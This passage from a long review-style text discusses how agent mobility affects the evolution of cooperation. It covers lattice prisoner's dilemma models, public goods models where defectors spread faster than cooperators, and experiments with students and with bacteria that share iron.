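Agents here choose when to move but not where. They also copy before they move, so an exploited cooperator has often become a defector before it can leave. Much of the protection comes from abstaining rather than moving. Once defectors have few cooperators left to exploit, abstainers quickly replace them. The few remaining clusters of cooperators then expand among the abstainers, because cooperators earn 1 each when they play each other, while an abstainer earns only σ.

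At densities of 0.59 and above, the three strategies coexisted for most payoffs. Below 0.59, cooperators took over the whole population, and did so over a wider range of payoffs as density fell. At densities between 0.05 and 0.10, either cooperators or abstainers took over, depending on the run. At 0.05 and below, abstainers always won because cooperators were too scattered to form clusters.

Cardinot and colleagues also found that two copying rules gave similar results once there were empty sites and agents could move. On a full lattice at T = 1.4 and σ = 0.5, by contrast, all three strategies survived under noisy copying, but cooperators died out if agents copied only those who earned more.

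### Following resources or reputation

Agents can also respond to their surroundings without judging their neighbours at all. In Inaba and Akiyama (2025), *Evolution of cooperation among migrating resource-oriented agents under environmental variability*, each site on a grid has a threshold, which is close to 0 near a source of resources and rises to 1 in the poorest places. A round runs as follows:

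1. Each source moves to an adjacent site with a set probability.
2. Agents play their eight neighbours, and an S-shaped formula turns each agent's total payoff into a fitness between 0 and 1.
3. An agent whose fitness is below the threshold of its site moves one site with probability p_M.
4. An agent whose fitness is below its threshold also copies its fittest neighbour, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake.

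An agent that earns nothing has a fitness of about 0.02, so it can settle only where resources are richest. A cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours has a fitness of 0.98 and can settle almost anywhere.

The main runs had 1,000 agents on a 400 × 200 grid, T = 1.2, S = −0.2 and no cooperators at the start. Cooperation did not take hold if the sources stayed still or if p_M was below about 0.2. With p_M above that level, a 10 per cent chance per round that a source moved was enough to establish cooperation, and more frequent moves had no further benefit.

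Inaba and Akiyama explain this by what happens in the rich areas. Defectors settle around sources that stay still, and then have no reason to move or change strategy. When a source moves, the defectors at the border fall below their thresholds and the group breaks up. Small groups of cooperators form in its place, because they can survive in poorer areas. Agents with low mobility cannot keep up with the changes.

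The threshold of 0.2 is not general. With p_M = 0.1, populations of fewer than about 2,000 agents cooperated more in a stable environment than in a changing one, while larger populations cooperated more in a changing one. The effect was also less visible when cooperators were present from the start. Only one move in ten in these runs was deliberately towards richer sites, so the agents are less directed than "resource-seeking" suggests. Because agents move between playing and copying, some of the benefit may come from the order of steps.

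The rate of movement mattered less in a related game studied by Li, Ge and Shi (2026) in *Involution Game with Migration and Spatial Heterogeneity of Social Resources*. Agents choose high or low effort in competing for a fixed resource, and all would be better off if everyone chose low effort. An agent may move next to another agent, and is more likely to do so if the other earned more. With all possible movement allowed, the richer of two regions, which had 1.5 times the resources of the other, attracted about 90 per cent of the agents. At low noise, the share choosing high effort depended on whether agents could move at all, but hardly on how readily they moved. Li and colleagues say in one passage that allowing movement reduced high effort, and in another that it increased it.

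Reputation gives agents information about their neighbours that outlasts a single round. In *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration* (Cong, Wu and colleagues, 2012), agents build up a score by cooperating and tend to leave neighbourhoods where scores are low. This promoted cooperation when density was fairly high and the temptation to defect was not too large, and it worked better when agents responded more strongly to reputation. Gibbons adds that high mobility reduced cooperation in this model, and that isolated agents tended to stay isolated. This isolation would explain why Cong and colleagues found the rule most useful in denser populations, where agents already have neighbours to judge.

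## What if cooperators and defectors move at different speeds?

When agents choose where to go, cooperators settle beside one another while defectors keep moving to find someone to exploit. Most models of random movement give every agent the same speed, so they cannot test whether the slow agents within a population are mostly cooperators and the fast ones mostly defectors.

Cooperators and defectors evolve different speeds in some models but not others. Cooperators often do better when defectors are faster. Most of the evidence for this comes from public goods games in which the population grows and shrinks, and only part of it applies to the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice.

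### Altruists that stay and egoists that leave

In *The spatial spread of altruism versus the evolutionary response of egoists*, Koella (2000) simulated individuals that each inherit how much they invest in helping their neighbours, to their own detriment. Two classes emerged, altruists who invest heavily and egoists who invest little or nothing. When interaction and dispersal distances could also evolve, altruists kept to short distances and egoists evolved longer ones.

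Offspring that settle near an altruistic parent are likely to be among altruists and receive help, while those that settle near an egoistic parent are likely to be among egoists and receive none. Egoists therefore gain more than altruists from sending their offspring far away, where some will land beside a cluster of altruists. The egoists remained common in Koella's model, but they did not stop altruism from spreading.

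The review *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups* describes another model, by Hamilton and Taborsky, in which the tendencies to cooperate and to disperse evolve independently. Either cooperators or defectors can become the dispersers, depending on how easily an individual finds a new group and how much it loses by being alone. Cooperators move less than defectors over most of the range of penalties for moving.

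How deaths occur also affects dispersal and social behaviour. In *Co-evolution between sociality and dispersal* (2012), dispersal fell and social behaviour spread when random individuals died within groups. When whole groups died out each generation, selection favoured frequent dispersal, and social behaviour evolved only if it barely reduced the individual's own fitness.

### When a whole population evolves one speed

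Le Galliard, Ferrière and Dieckmann (2005), in *Adaptive Evolution of Social Traits*, also let altruism and movement evolve together, but their population did not split into two types. Each individual inherits two numbers, with small random changes: its mobility m, here the rate at which it tries to step to an empty neighbouring site, and its investment in altruism, u. It divides its help evenly among the n sites linked to its own. Its birth rate is

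baseline − νm − κuᵞ + help received from neighbours,

where ν sets the cost of moving, and κ and γ set the cost of helping. Moving therefore costs offspring, unlike in most of the lattice models, where it is free. The benefit of moving is that it can bring an individual, and those like it, more empty space in which to reproduce.

Altruism evolves when enough of the help goes to other altruists. In this model, selection favours an extra unit of help if giving it reduces the helper's births by less than (1 − 1/n) × R, where n is the number of neighbours and R is the chance that a neighbour of a rare altruist is an altruist of the same kind. If nobody moves, R is 1/n, so with four neighbours the limit is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19 births per unit of help. Movement separates relatives, which lowers R and makes altruism harder to evolve. In an earlier model by Le Galliard and colleagues, which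 fixed everyone's mobility, high altruism evolved only where mobility was low (*The Adaptive Dynamics of Altruism*, 2003).

Altruism also affects movement. Helpful neighbours are a reason to stay, but their help raises the birth rate, which fills the surrounding sites and makes it more valuable to find empty space. The second effect is stronger over a wide range of altruism, so more altruistic populations can evolve to be more mobile.

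When Le Galliard and colleagues raised the cost of moving within an intermediate range, altruism increased, neighbourhoods filled up, and the population moved more despite the higher cost. Giving each site fewer neighbours also increased both altruism and movement. When birth and death rates changed, more altruism went with less movement, but the differences were mostly too small to detect in real species.

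The usual picture still fits how altruism first arises in this model. Starting from selfish, highly mobile ancestors, populations evolved to help more and move less. Mobility fell before altruism rose if each extra unit of help cost only slightly more than the last, but a modest amount of altruism evolved before mobility fell if each extra unit cost much more.

Only Koella's population split, most likely because its egoists could evolve to disperse far from their parents, whereas individuals in the model of Le Galliard and colleagues move one link at a time. The shape of the network is a less likely reason, because Le Galliard and colleagues got similar results on their random network and in a few runs on a regular square lattice. They also mention naked mole rats, which have a dispersing form that does little cooperative work, as a possible real case of the split.

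### How faster defectors can help cooperators

If egoists do evolve to travel further, cooperators may benefit. Wakano, Nowak and Hauert (2009), in *Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods*, found this effect in a public goods game, although one would expect wandering defectors to harm cooperators by breaking into their clusters.

In their model, groups of up to eight individuals form at random to play the game. Each cooperator contributes 1 to the pool, which is multiplied by r. Individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, so population size depends on payoffs. Births also need empty space. Groups are smaller when the population is sparse, since some of the eight places stay empty.

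A cooperator that contributes 1 to a group of S members gets back r/S from its own contribution. At r = 2.4, it gets back 1.2 in a group of two but only 0.4 in a group of six. Defectors therefore gain ground when the population is dense, the pool shrinks and the population falls. Groups then become small enough for cooperators to gain from their own contributions, and cooperators recover.

Let C and D be the densities of cooperators and defectors at a point on a plane, and w = 1 − C − D the share of empty space. With the birth and death rates that Wakano and colleagues used, the densities change at the rates

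- for cooperators, μ_C∇²C + C[w(f_C + 1) − 1.2]
- for defectors, μ_D∇²D + D[w(f_D + 1) − 1.2]

Here f_C and f_D are the average payoffs, 1 is the birth rate with no payoff, and 1.2 is the death rate. The first term in each line describes movement. The symbol ∇² measures how far the density at a point lies below the density around it, so individuals flow from crowded places to emptier ones. The constants μ_C and μ_D set how fast each type spreads.

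Without the movement terms, the population dies out if r is below about 2.37. Between that value and about 6.5, cooperators and defectors can coexist, provided that the population starts with enough individuals and not too many defectors. Movement changes these outcomes when defectors are faster:

| Multiplier r | Everyone mixes | Defectors spread faster than cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | Population dies out | Both persist in spots and stripes (10 times as fast) |
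| 2.34 | Population dies out | Both persist in patterns that keep changing (twice as fast) |
| 2.4 | Both coexist evenly | Both coexist in spots and stripes (10 times as fast) |

The patterns also raised the ratio of cooperators to defectors and the population size. When cooperators were the faster type, movement made almost no difference, except in a small region near r = 2.37.

Wakano and colleagues describe how the patches form along a line. A small surplus of cooperators in one place makes both types multiply there. The defectors spread out faster and harm the cooperators on either side, so the densities of both types fall in those areas. Further away, where defectors are now scarce, cooperators multiply and start another patch. Defectors find every productive patch quickly but also leave quickly, which limits how much they can exploit each one.

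### Why an even mixture breaks up

To work out how much faster the defectors must be, one can calculate whether a slight unevenness in the population grows or fades. Roy, Anwar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* for the same game with r = 4, groups of up to 30 and a death rate of 1.3. If everyone mixes, this population settles at densities of about 0.020 for cooperators and 0.102 for defectors.

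Suppose that one place has slightly more cooperators or defectors than this. Their equations give the following effects on growth there:

| Effect of a small surplus of | On the growth of cooperators | On the growth of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | +0.25 | +1.76 |
| Defectors | −0.18 | −0.39 |

Extra cooperators help both types, and extra defectors harm both. Without movement, a surplus of cooperators corrects itself, because it produces many more defectors, who then hold the cooperators back.

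Movement flattens any uneven pattern. Let p be the rate at which it flattens a pattern in the cooperators, which is higher for narrow patches than for wide ones. If defectors spread K times as fast, it flattens their pattern at the rate Kp. The pattern as a whole grows if

(0.25 − p)(−0.39 − Kp) + 0.18 × 1.76 < 0.

At a patch width for which p is 0.1, the left side is about 0.24 if both types are equally fast (K = 1), and the pattern fades. If defectors are 30 times as fast, the left side is about −0.19 and the pattern grows, because the extra defectors that the patch produces disperse before they can hold back its cooperators.

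At these settings, a pattern can grow only if defectors spread more than about 17.5 times as fast as cooperators. The mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1952 that movement could create patterns in this way, and biologists call the effect a Turing instability.

Patches can persist after the conditions that produced them have changed. When Roy and colleagues lowered K again after patches had formed, the patches remained at K = 11 and even at K = 8.6. Whether a population has patches at these speeds therefore depends on its history.

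### Cooperators at the hubs of a network

Roy and colleagues placed a population at each of 1,000 nodes of a network instead of on a plane. Nodes had ten links on average, and a few hubs had many more. Without movement, cooperators outnumbered defectors at none of the nodes. When defectors spread 100 times as fast as cooperators, cooperators outnumbered them at about 35 per cent of the nodes. The average density of cooperators rose from 0.020 to 0.102 and that of defectors from 0.102 to 0.167, so cooperators' share of the population rose from about 16 to 38 per cent.

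Cooperators were in the majority more than twice as often in the best-connected fifth of the nodes as in the least connected fifth. But the correlation between a node's number of links and a cooperative majority was only about 0.17, so defectors were still in the majority at many hubs.

To explain this, Roy and colleagues treated each node as if it exchanged individuals with one average population, at a rate proportional to its number of links. With few links, the node has only one stable state, in which defectors dominate. With more links, a state with many more cooperators also becomes stable. Both states are possible for a range of numbers of links, and small initial differences determine which one a node reaches. This accounts for the mixed results at hubs, but Roy and colleagues say it does not explain why the average densities rise.

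In some of the runs with patches, raising the multiplier r lowered the density of cooperators. Roy and colleagues attribute this to defectors gaining more from the larger pool.

### When cooperators head for the best places

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma*, modelled the public good as a substance that spreads through space. Cooperators produce it and everyone consumes it. At the default settings, cooperators grow at the rate 5φ − 3 and defectors at 6φ − 3.7, where φ is the concentration of the good, and crowding reduces both rates by the same amount. The rates are equal at φ = 0.7. Cooperators grow faster below that concentration and defectors grow faster above it, so a mixed population settles at φ = 0.7, with about 70 per cent cooperators.

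This even mixture could break up in two ways. The Turing instability, which arose when defectors spread much faster than cooperators, tended to raise both cooperation and the amount of the good. The other instability, which arose when cooperators were strongly drawn towards higher concentrations of the good, tended to lower both.

This seems to contradict the lattice models in which agents that look for better sites bring about cooperation. Crowding probably explains the difference. On the lattice, each agent has its own site, and being surrounded by cooperators is simply an advantage. In this model, cooperators who gather around the good also slow one another's growth, much as cooperators on the ring of patches in Zhang and Zhao's learning study lost payoff by clustering.

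Yao, Xu and Cooney (2025), in *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, found a similar contrast in a different game, the hawk–dove game. It has the same order of payoffs as the snowdrift game, with hawks as defectors and doves as cooperators. To check whether the contrast depended on the type of model, they simulated individuals on a line of patches and also wrote equations for smooth densities like those above.

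When individuals moved at random and hawks were faster than doves, the simulations of individuals and the equations both produced patches, and the population and average payoff rose for hawks and doves. When individuals moved towards higher payoffs, the simulations gave a smaller population and a lower average payoff. The equations gave less consistent results, which depended on how fast hawks and doves moved.

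With equal speeds and strong enough attraction to payoffs, the equations also failed, because patterns kept growing no matter how narrow they were, which is impossible for real animals. Yao and colleagues removed the problem by making hawks faster or by letting individuals sense payoffs over a distance. Results from smooth equations with directed movement therefore need to be checked against simulations of individuals. The benefit from faster random movement by hawks also appeared in such simulations.

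### Defectors that leave for another colony

In all of these models, a mixture of cooperators and defectors can survive, or temporarily recover, when both move at the same speed. Bairagya and Chakraborty, in *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, start from a true prisoner's dilemma, with T above 1 and S below 0. In an isolated colony, defectors replace the cooperators, then earn nothing from one another and die out.

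Their example is the queenless ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*. Small workers do the colony's work, while larger ants reproduce without working. These cheaters also migrate between colonies more often than the workers do.

Bairagya and Chakraborty model two colonies, each well mixed, with migration rates μ_C for cooperators and μ_D for defectors. Residents kill a fraction h of the migrants that arrive, which the study calls hostility. Migration therefore costs defectors hμ_D per head and cooperators hμ_C. A few cooperators in a failing colony of defectors earn S from each encounter, while the defectors earn nothing from one another. Cooperators can recover there only if the extra deaths among migrating defectors outweigh this loss:

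h(μ_D − μ_C) > |S|.

With S = −0.1 and half of all migrants killed, the defectors' migration rate must exceed the cooperators' by more than 0.2 to rescue a colony in this state. If residents accept every migrant (h = 0), no difference in speed can rescue it. Unequal migration still helps cooperators, but it does not remove the risk of extinction.

Faster migration helps the ant colonies because it gets more defectors killed, whereas in the public goods models defectors do less damage because they spread out. Hostility could therefore benefit the colony as a whole, even though it also kills some migrating workers.

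### What carries over to the lattice

The patch-forming models differ from the lattice prisoner's dilemma in several assumptions:

| Public goods models with unequal speeds | Weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice |
|---|---|
| The population grows and shrinks with payoffs | The number of agents is fixed |
| Cooperating pays for itself in small enough groups | A cooperator never gains from its own cooperation |
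| Cooperators can survive or recover in a mixed population | Cooperators die out in a mixed population |
| Everyone at the same place mixes | Each agent plays with its own neighbours |
| Offspring inherit both strategy and speed | Agents copy strategies, and all have the same mobility |

The first difference matters most, because Wakano and colleagues found that cooperation disappeared, with or without space, when they held the population density constant. Turing patterns between only two strategies also need a density that can vary. In a lattice model, agents can gather in some places and leave others empty, but defectors that earn nothing do not die. The calculation above also requires a steady, evenly spread mixture of cooperators and defectors that movement can break up. In the weak game, the only steady, evenly spread states are everyone cooperating and everyone defecting.

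In the smooth equations, individuals at the same point always mix, so cooperators cannot protect one another by forming solid blocks. *Ecological feedback on diffusion dynamics* makes this assumption explicit, since individuals in different patches never play one another. Cooperators on a lattice can form protective blocks even at a constant density. Wakano and colleagues say that even a little migration would severely challenge cooperation in lattice models, but this is too strong for sparse lattices, where slight movement raised cooperation above the level of immobile agents.

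The movement of cooperators and the movement of defectors still have separate effects. On a lattice, cooperators open gaps in their clusters when they move, and defectors need those gaps to do most of their damage. Suppose that cooperators have a mobility of 0.01 and defectors 0.3, that agents copy before they move, and that an agent's mobility changes with its strategy. A two-by-two block of cooperators in open space would then stay whole for about 50 rounds on average, compared with about five when everyone has a mobility of 0.1. Most defectors that reached the block in that time would find it intact, switch to cooperation and slow down.

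Gains would also outnumber losses along the edge of a larger cluster. If an empty site lies between a cooperator on the edge and a single defector, the defector steps into it with probability 0.3/4 per round and the cooperator with probability 0.01/4. The cluster would therefore be 30 times as likely to gain a member as to lose one. If both had the same mobility, the chances would be equal.

Fast defectors would do more damage early in a run, however, because they would reach isolated pairs of cooperators sooner and destroy them. Whether cooperators came out ahead would depend on how many blocks of four or more survived the opening rounds, and therefore on the density.

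Mangold and colleagues' study of learning agents comes closest to this case. Their defectors tended to roam, while their cooperators tended to stay and copy. High mobility still led to defection, but random choices also kept taking cooperators out of their clusters. Running Vainstein and colleagues' model with a separate m for each strategy would show whether slow cooperators can withstand fast defectors on a lattice.

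## Do experiments with people and microbes bear the models out?

In most of the models, agents always cooperate or always defect until they copy someone who earned more. People don't behave this way, which weakens the case that clusters protect cooperators, even when no one moves. Bacteria fit the assumption better because each cell inherits its strategy. But when experimenters slow bacteria down, they often also slow the spread of the substances the bacteria share.

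### People on a fixed lattice

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 play the weak game on school computers across the Spanish region of Aragón. They placed 625 students on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a scale-free network, in which most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have many. Players on this network had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

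In each round, a student chose one action to play against all neighbours. A student earned 7 points for mutual cooperation, 10 for exploiting a cooperator, and nothing against a defector, so T was 10/7, or about 1.43. This lies between 4/3 and 3/2, so copy-the-best agents would behave exactly as they do at T = 1.4. The students were paid real money and did not know when the game would end.

On both networks, about 60 per cent of students cooperated at first. The share soon fell to about 40 per cent, then declined slowly to around 30 per cent over the 51 rounds. The two curves were nearly identical, although earlier models had predicted that hubs would greatly help cooperators. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which fits a model to the same data, puts the later level at about 35 per cent on both networks.

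Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues describe 30 per cent cooperation as much lower than the models predict. The gap is fairly small for the lattice, though, because immobile copy-the-best agents on a full lattice settle at roughly 39 per cent cooperation. The students' level of cooperation is therefore weak evidence against the lattice model, and the way they chose is much stronger evidence.

Each student's screen showed what the neighbours had done in the last round and how much they had earned per link. The largest payoff gap a student could see did not predict the student's next action, but the student's own last action and the neighbours' last actions did. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when their neighbours were cooperative and, if anything, were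 less likely to. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call people who play this way moody conditional cooperators. Some other students cooperated in nearly every round or defected in nearly every round, whatever their neighbours did.

These habits matter most at the edge of a cluster. A copy-the-best defector facing a flat edge would switch and join the cluster, but a student in its place would ignore the cooperators' higher earnings and probably defect again. A student on the edge of the cluster is also a little less likely to cooperate than one deeper inside, because they have a defecting neighbour. The cluster can therefore lose members from its edge even if nobody moves.

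If clusters of people don't hold together anyway, movement has much less to break up. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), four members of the same team had already built a model from the habits people showed in an earlier experiment. In the model, cooperation was the same in a well-mixed population as on very different networks.

The earlier experiment, reported by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), used the same kind of payoffs on a smaller lattice. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, also found no significant effect of the network. Their groups of 24 people played a public goods game on five layouts, ranging from separate cliques to a random network.

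Network structure can matter, depending on who occupies which position. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Offers became fairer when people with a strong preference for fairness occupied the hubs. But the ultimatum game is not the prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenters assigned people to positions, so the result is only weak evidence on whether cooperators would gather by themselves.

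### Mixing people up

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also ran 59 rounds, reshuffling every student's neighbours each round. This is close to a well-mixed population, whereas the first part of the experiment had no movement. Cooperation in the reshuffled rounds began at about the low level reached in the first part, then declined slowly.

More students also became near-constant defectors. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that moody conditional cooperators gave up because retaliation is pointless against neighbours who will be gone in the next round. This is the older argument about meeting again, which applies to people because they respond to what happened to them. But the same students played the reshuffled rounds second, after they had begun to learn from being exploited, so experience could explain some or all of the change.

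A design with separate groups avoids this problem. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed data from 400 players. Fifteen groups played on a fixed lattice, and ten played with neighbours who changed after every interaction. The fixed lattice did not promote cooperation here either.

People seem to cooperate about as much at one end of the mobility scale as at the other, so they probably don't show the sharp decline from slow to fast populations found in the simulations. Intermediate mobility could still have an effect, since slight movement on the lattice can produce more cooperation than either extreme.

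### People who choose where to go

Two teams ran experiments in which people could move around a grid. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez held their sessions in Lausanne (*Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, 2015), and Efferson, Roca and colleagues held theirs in Zurich (*Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, 2016). Both grids had joined opposite edges, and people played with everyone in the eight sites around them.

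| | Lausanne | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| People who could choose where to go | 80, in groups of 20 | 66, in groups of 31 and 35 |
| Grid | 8 × 8, about 31% full | 12 × 12, 20–25% full |
| Rounds | 50, played twice by each group | 100 |
| Longest move | One site | Four sites in any direction |
| Charge for moving | None | None |
| What players knew about their neighbours | Their positions and current strategies | Their positions, and the player's own earnings |
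| Comparison | Earlier experiments without movement | 66 other people, placed at random each round |

In Lausanne, cooperation fell from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent and stayed there. Clusters of cooperators appeared when a few people near one another happened to cooperate at the same time, but dissolved within a few rounds as cooperators on the boundary got tired of being exploited and either left or defected.

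Antonioni and colleagues attribute the result to movement being a blunt way to choose partners, since a cooperator who walks away from a defector also leaves any cooperators nearby. In other experiments, where people could cut and form links one at a time, cooperation rose. Antonioni's group concludes that people need full control over their choice of partners before clusters can help much.

The payoffs also favoured defection. Exploiting a cooperator earned 8 points, mutual cooperation 6, mutual defection 2 and being exploited 0, so a player always earned 2 points more per neighbour by defecting. The average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about 4 during a game. When both have four neighbours, a cooperator earns more than a defector only if the cooperator has at least two more cooperating neighbours. Even defectors earned 2 points from each other, so everyone had a reason to crowd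 together.

The comparison with immobile people is loose because Antonioni and colleagues had no immobile group. They relied on earlier experiments on full grids, where by their account cooperation also settled at around 20 per cent. In the largest of those, in Aragón, it settled nearer 30 per cent, with gentler payoffs. The data from Antonioni and colleagues show that movement by one site did not rescue cooperation, but they can't show whether it did any harm.

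In Zurich, cooperation among people who could choose where to go stayed at about 40 per cent from around round 10 to round 90. The comparison groups cooperated significantly less. Efferson and colleagues estimate that being able to choose made the odds of cooperating about 2.4 times as high, which would mean a little over 20 per cent cooperation in the comparison groups.

In each round, the experimenters copied the layout of occupied sites from a session in which people had chosen their own positions, then randomly assigned players in a comparison group to those sites. The two groups therefore had identical neighbourhood sizes throughout and differed only in whether players chose their positions or were assigned them.

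When players could choose their location, cooperators and defectors earned the same on average over the last 50 rounds. In the comparison groups, cooperators earned less than defectors by 28 per cent of the sum that each player received per round. Efferson and colleagues split this gap into separate causes and found that only sorting changed. Cooperators who chose where to go ended up near other cooperators more often than defectors did.

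They managed this even though nobody could see what a new neighbourhood was like before moving there. Cooperators tended to leave places where few neighbours had cooperated, much like the simulated agents that walk away from defectors. Defectors' decisions to move were not clearly related to how cooperative their neighbours were. They tended to leave small neighbourhoods, which were slightly more cooperative on average, so some probably walked away from people they could have exploited.

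Players also seem to have moved away instead of defecting. Those who asked to move had to say what they would do if the move succeeded and if someone else took the site. Among those who had cooperated in the previous round, 78 per cent planned to cooperate after a successful move, but only 48 per cent planned to if they were stuck. Exploited cooperators in the models can escape in a similar way, because agents move before they copy others.

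The payoffs in the Zurich game made cooperation easier for people with few neighbours. A cooperator gave up the whole sum for that round, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the cooperator and their neighbours. With one neighbour, the cooperator got back exactly what they gave. With two they lost a third, and with three they lost half. On a grid less than a quarter full, many people would have had only one or two neighbours. This may help explain why Zurich had about twice as much cooperation as Lausanne, but it can't explain the gap between the two sets of groups, which had the same neighbourhoods.

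How far players can move may matter too. The Lausanne players could move only one site at a time on a fairly full grid, and Gibbons's fleeing agents cooperated little under the same conditions. The two experiments also differed in their payoffs and in what players could see, so comparing them can't show which difference was decisive.

Neither experiment supports the idea that slow individuals cooperate and fast ones defect. In Zurich, cooperators moved in 32 per cent of rounds and defectors in 30 per cent, a difference well within chance. In Lausanne, cooperators may have moved slightly more often than defectors. The learning agents of Mangold and colleagues, among which defectors did most of the moving, did not match people's behaviour in these experiments. Unlike a simple lattice cooperator, a person who cooperates can leave out of resentment at being exploited. Antonioni and colleagues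 call some of this movement spite, because leaving a defector did not raise the cooperator's own payoff.

No experiment has yet tested the population claim directly in people. Such a test would keep the game, group size and density fixed while the experimenters moved people at random at different rates, for instance never, once every hundred rounds, once every ten rounds and every round. The Aragón students and the groups analysed by Grujić and colleagues cover only the two ends of that range. The Zurich comparison groups were at the fast end, and people in the Lausanne groups chose their own movements.

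### Bacteria that share iron

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* comes closer to the agents in the models. Most cells release siderophores, shared molecules that bind iron. Some mutants make few or none and still take up the iron. Such a mutant is an unconditional defector, and its offspring inherit the strategy.

When researchers grow producers and mutants together, a thicker medium stops the mutants from overwhelming the producers, according to the review *Bacterial cooperation in the wild and in the clinic*. This seems to match what the lattice models predict for slow populations, since cells move less in a thick medium.

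Siderophores also travel less far in a thicker medium, so the cell that made them gets more of the benefit. The review describes production as becoming "less cooperative and more selfish" as the medium thickens. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*, another review, explains the result entirely by the slower spread of siderophores. In the terms of the spatial game, thickening the medium lowers the mobility of the agents, shortens the distance over which they interact and reduces the temptation to defect. Because all three change at once, the result is consistent with the link between slow movement and cooperation but is only weak evidence for it.

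A model in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* shows how much the second effect could do without any change in how cells move. Its parameter λ measures how far the shared good spreads, and κ is roughly the effective number of neighbours per cell. When λ is small, producing the good pays if

b/c > 1 + λ(κ − 1)/κ,

where b is the total benefit and c the cost to the producer. With λ = 0.1 and four neighbours, the benefit has to exceed the cost by only about 8 per cent. If the good doesn't spread at all, any benefit above the cost is enough, and there is no dilemma left. The model therefore predicts more cooperation in thicker surroundings even if the cells never move.

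In *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009) tested movement more directly by varying how the cells themselves dispersed, again with siderophores as the cooperative trait. Limited dispersal did not favour cooperation. Cells that stayed put were surrounded by more relatives, which should help producers, but they also competed with those relatives for resources. The two effects cancelled out, as the biologist Peter Taylor had predicted for the simplest case.

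Cooperation did better when cells dispersed in groups. Relatives then stayed together, while competition between them eased because the groups spread out.

The weak game has nothing like this competition for resources, so the bacteria are closer to Zhang and Zhao's learning agents, among whom cooperators also gained nothing from clustering. The experiment also points to an unstated assumption in most lattice models, that agents leave their clusters one at a time. A cluster that moved as a unit would lose no agents through evaporation.

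Results with siderophores depend heavily on how researchers grow the bacteria. *Optimised chronic infection models* tested siderophore mutants in a solid medium built to resemble a wound. After 48 hours the mutants had a relative fitness of 1, meaning they did as well as the normal strain. The same paper reports that many earlier experiments used a mutant with numerous other mutations, some in genes likely to affect growth. These other mutations may explain part of the apparent disadvantage or advantage of cheating in those experiments.

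### When movement is itself the shared good

In some microbes, cooperation makes movement possible. Swarms of *Bacillus subtilis* need surfactin, a substance that some cells secrete and all can use to spread across a surface. *Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates* reports that mutants without surfactin spread quickly when closely related producers surrounded them, until the swarming collapsed. Contact with an unrelated swarm made the mutants much less competitive. Here defection reduces mobility, so slow populations could easily turn out to be less cooperative even if low mobility favors cooperation.

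Dispersal can also rescue a community. *Dispersal promotes stability and persistence of exploited yeast mutualisms* describes experiments with two yeast strains that depend on each other and a third that exploits them. It reports that moving cells of these strains from source communities to others helped the partnerships last. New arrivals can replace a partner that a community has lost, which random steps on a single lattice rarely do. The game also differs from the prisoner's dilemma because each partner needs what the other makes.

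A clean experiment with microbes would change how far cells move without changing how far the shared good spreads. A good that stays attached to the cell and benefits only the cells touching it would make this possible, because thickening the medium to slow the cells would not also keep the good closer to its producer. Growing a strain that makes such a good alongside a non-producing mutant, with cells moving at several speeds and one set of cultures completely mixed, would come close to the lattice simulations. The experiment would still have to control for crowding, which cancelled the benefit of staying put in the experiment by Kümmerli and colleagues.
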